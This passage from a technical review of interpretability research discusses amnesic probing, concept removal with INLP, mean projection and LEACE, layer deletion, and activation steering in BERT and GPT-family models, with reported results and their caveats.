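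In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues masked each word, so BERT had to predict it from context, which it did correctly 57% of the time. Removing dependency labels with INLP took 820 directions, more than the vectors have dimensions, so nothing remained and accuracy was 4.7% whether those directions or random ones were removed. The result for coarse parts of speech was more useful. Accuracy was 33.3% after removing the property and 54.6% after removing random directions. Removing the property cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In one case the model replaced "and" with "rotate". It seems to need part-of-speech information mainly to recognise that a grammatical word belongs in the gap.

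### Importance at different layers

To compare layers, Elazar and colleagues removed a property from one layer and let the remaining layers process the altered vectors as usual. With unmasked words, coarse parts of speech and entities mattered most at layer 11, where removing them caused drops of 41.0 and 31.1 points. Under the pipeline account, parts of speech should matter early, so only the entity result fits.

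The results for masked words were very different. Removing coarse part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and again at layer 12, while the most harmful layers were layer 4 for entities and layers 5 to 7 for phrase boundaries. Yet a probe could read the masked word's part of speech accurately only towards the top of the network. A property is therefore not necessarily easiest to read at the layer where removing it does the most harm.

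Later layers can also restore what INLP removes. When the words were unmasked and INLP had removed coarse part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can read, and Elazar and colleagues left the CLS and SEP vectors unchanged, so later layers could rebuild the property from what remained. The model may therefore use a property even if removing it at an early layer causes only a small loss, because later layers may rebuild it.

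### Damage to other information

*Amnesic Probing* relies on removing one property without harming others, which is difficult if the properties share directions. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that INLP can also remove features that the main task needs. For example, a classifier trained to recognise nouns may rely partly on meaning, so projecting out its direction also removes some of the meaning. Almost every further projection also shortens the vectors.

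Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes only one direction per class, the one between that class's average vector and the average of the other classes. LEACE also uses the labels to choose what to remove, and provably removes everything a linear classifier could use. The table shows word-prediction accuracy for unmasked words, with the result for random directions in brackets. Accuracy before removal was 94.12%.

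| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
| Parts of speech, fine | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |

In this repetition, INLP failed its control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions harmed word prediction even more. The gentler methods reduced probes to roughly the majority-class level while harming word prediction far less. Their results still support the claim that BERT uses all three properties, but removing dependency labels lowers word prediction by 7 to 15 points rather than about 85.

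However, the random control is easier to pass with these methods. Removing 12 to 45 random directions out of 768 barely affects BERT, but the directions between class averages probably have much more variance than random ones. A stricter control would remove random directions that account for as much variance as the property's directions. Extreme values can also distort the averages used in mean projection, as Dobrzeniecka and colleagues note, and BERT has coordinates with very large values.

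### The Rediscovery Hypothesis

In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) proposed that a model cannot predict words well without linguistic information, so any good language model must rediscover structures that linguists have described. They tested this by pruning RoBERTa and two older models, which means deleting some of the weights and retraining the rest. If linguistic information were a by-product of spare capacity, pruning should lower probe scores before it harms word prediction.

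Removing up to 60% of the weights did little harm to the models' performance on their training tasks. As that performance got worse, probe scores generally fell too, which supports the hypothesis. However, the two were not correlated in the best-performing versions of CoVe, a recurrent translation model.

Nikoulina and colleagues also offer a proof. Let $X$ be a text and $T$ its linguistic labels, such as parts of speech. For a token $w$ with vector $h$, they define

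$$\rho = \frac{I(T;X)}{H(X)}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{I(w;h)}{H(X)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the text's information that the labels carry, and $\sigma$ measures how much the vector reveals about its token. A vector $\tilde h$ with no information about the labels can contain at most $(1-\rho)H(X)$, so

$$I(w;h) - I(w;\tilde h) \ge (\rho + \sigma - 1)\,H(X)$$

Removing the labels must therefore make word prediction worse if $\rho + \sigma$ is greater than 1. But a vector cannot hold more information about a token than the token itself contains, so $\sigma$ is small in any sentence of ordinary length. If one token carries a tenth of the sentence's information, the theorem applies only when $\rho$ is above 0.9. The real labels in the study had $\rho$ values of only 0.18 to 0.42, so the theorem does not appear to cover them.

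The experiments still agree with the predicted order. When Nikoulina and colleagues applied INLP to BERT's last layer, the prediction loss rose by 0.13 for entities, which had the lowest $\rho$, and by 0.54, 0.70 and 0.87 for three part-of-speech schemes with increasing $\rho$. Some of this pattern may come from INLP itself. In a test with artificial labels, the loss rose more steeply above a $\rho$ of about 0.4. They attribute this to INLP needing more rounds and so removing more information.

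These results are compatible with Ravichander's because the two studies examine different tasks. Predicting every word in a text may require a lot of grammar. A question-answering model only has to locate an answer, so it may ignore much of the grammar it learned from word prediction.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Researchers can also test a whole layer by removing it. Deleting layer $\ell$ from a model like GPT-2 sets its contribution $F_\ell$ to zero but leaves the residual connection in place. Swapping two neighbouring layers tests whether their order matters. In the normal order, they produce

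$$h + F_\ell(h) + F_{\ell+1}\big(h + F_\ell(h)\big)$$

If $F_\ell(h)$ is small enough that it hardly affects the next layer, the output of the two layers is close to $h + F_\ell(h) + F_{\ell+1}(h)$, which is the same whichever layer comes first.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran both tests on text-generating models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, using a million tokens of text and no retraining. They report that the models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy. The middle layers mattered least, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or moving the first layer severely damaged the models' predictions, and so did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other did almost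 no harm.

These findings bear on the question in the title of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), but measuring how well a model performs after a layer is deleted may underestimate what that layer does when it is present. Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections let a model combine many shallow paths through its layers, so other paths can compensate when one is removed.

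Merchant removed BERT's upper layers before fine-tuning the remaining five on SQuAD, so those five could adapt. Deleting layers after training would instead show which ones the finished model relies on. For example, deleting layers 7 to 9 from a trained SQuAD model would test whether its answers depend on the phase in which the question's tokens cluster with those of its supporting fact.

### Four stages in text-generating models

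Lad and colleagues used these experiments and further measurements to propose that text-generating models go through four stages. Some of their evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that applies the output layer to intermediate vectors to see what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. They also counted neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens (prediction neurons) or lower it (suppression neurons).

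| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence | Closest phase in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | joins nearby tokens into words and names | early attention favours nearby tokens; deleting the first layer is catastrophic | entities with mentions and attributes |
| Feature engineering | builds features from context | probe scores rise in earlier studies, but the logit lens shows little progress | entities; question with supporting fact |
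| Prediction ensembling | turns features into candidate next tokens | prediction neurons increase from about the middle and peak about 85% of the way up | answer extraction |
| Residual sharpening | removes features that interfere with the prediction | suppression neurons are most common in the last layers | answer extraction |

Both accounts have four steps, but the steps do not line up, so the shared number is partly a coincidence. Van Aken's first phase, topical clusters, has no clear equivalent in the decoder models. Neither does the matching of a question with a fact, as expected, since Lad and colleagues tested the models on ordinary text. The accounts agree best on the two ends of the network, where early layers combine neighbouring tokens and late layers prepare the output.

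In one respect, the evidence for the stages is stronger than the evidence for BERT's phases, because it includes numerical measurements over a million tokens and several model families. But deleting layers mainly distinguishes the first and last layers from the rest. The boundaries between the middle stages depend on neuron counts, attention patterns and the logit lens, which are observational, like van Aken's plots. Lad and colleagues describe the evidence as tentative and the boundaries as fuzzy, and note that individual tokens may follow different paths.

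### Steering along a principal component

A direction found by PCA can also be tested by adding it to the vectors. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides work of this kind into reading, which locates the representation of a concept such as truthfulness or emotion, and control, which tries to change the model's behaviour through it. For a component $u$ at layer $\ell$, the researcher replaces each chosen token vector with

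$$h_i^{(\ell)} + \alpha u$$

and runs the remaining layers. If the direction affects the answer, the output should change as $\alpha$ grows, and more than it does for a random direction of the same length. Very large values of $\alpha$ are uninformative, because the later layers then receive vectors unlike any they met in training.

Each of van Aken's components comes from a single question and may mean nothing for another. A fair test would use many questions to find a direction, then try that direction on new questions.

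The choice of which tokens to shift also matters. At the last layer, adding $\alpha u$ to every token changes every start score by the same amount, $\alpha\, S \cdot u$. The softmax cancels this, so the predicted answer cannot change, however important the direction is. The researcher needs to add $\alpha u$ only to selected tokens, such as those of a rival answer. Shifting one token changes its log-odds against any other by $\alpha\, S \cdot u$.

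With the eight vectors, this test would show that the PCA plot leaves out a direction that affects the score. Both plotted directions have $S \cdot u = 0$, so moving a token along them doesn't change its score. PCA discards the first coordinate, but adding 2 to that coordinate of a non-answer token raises its score from −5 to 5, the same score as the answer tokens.

Steering can also succeed at one layer and fail at another. Lad and colleagues cite experiments on sentiment and truth in which changing the vectors had the most effect in the feature-engineering stage, well before the output. A direction that clearly separates the possible answers in BERT's last layer may therefore be a poor choice for testing how the model computes the answer.

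### Changing the grammar in a question-answering BERT

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, intervened on BERT trained on SQuAD. They wrote ambiguous sentences such as "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", followed by "Who was desperate?" The answer could be both groups or only the men, depending on how the sentence is parsed. They trained probes to predict how far apart words are in the grammatical tree. Then they held each probe fixed, adjusted the token vectors by gradient descent until the probe's output matched one of the two readings, and passed the adjusted vectors through the rest of BERT.

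The first test used a 24-layer BERT that predicts masked words. In sentences where the verb could be singular or plural, adjusting the vectors to the plural reading made plural verbs more likely. With the best probe, this effect was significant at layers including 6 to 14. The masked-word model therefore appears to use the grammatical information that the probe reads.

The question-answering model responded differently. Probes could read its grammar well, and the adjusted vectors had the intended structure, but the answer depended less on the choice of reading than on the choice of layer. The probability that the answer began with the first group stayed around 0.9. Tucker and colleagues conclude that the model may not use this grammatical information, but say they cannot prove it.

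*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) points out that a model may store the same grammatical information in several places. If the probe reads one copy and the model uses another, adjusting the vectors based on the probe will leave the answer unchanged. The paper proposes hiding a random part of the vector at each step of the probe's training, so that the probe learns to use all the copies. The 2021 result is therefore weak evidence that question-answering BERT ignores grammar, though it does show that a good probe score doesn't guarantee that what the probe reads influences the answer.

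Ramnath's and De Cao's studies also used BERT trained on SQuAD, but they measured the importance of particular words rather than properties such as coreference. Elazar, Dobrzeniecka and Nikoulina each ran amnesic probing experiments on BERT models that had not been trained to answer questions, and Lad deleted layers from text-generating models. None of these studies tested the information about supporting facts that matters most to van Aken's account.

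Van Aken's bAbI model would be a good place to start. A researcher could remove the distinction between relevant and irrelevant sentences from one layer at a time, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random directions of equal variance. If the model uses this distinction in the third quarter of its layers to find the answer, removing it there should lower accuracy more than removing it at the top.
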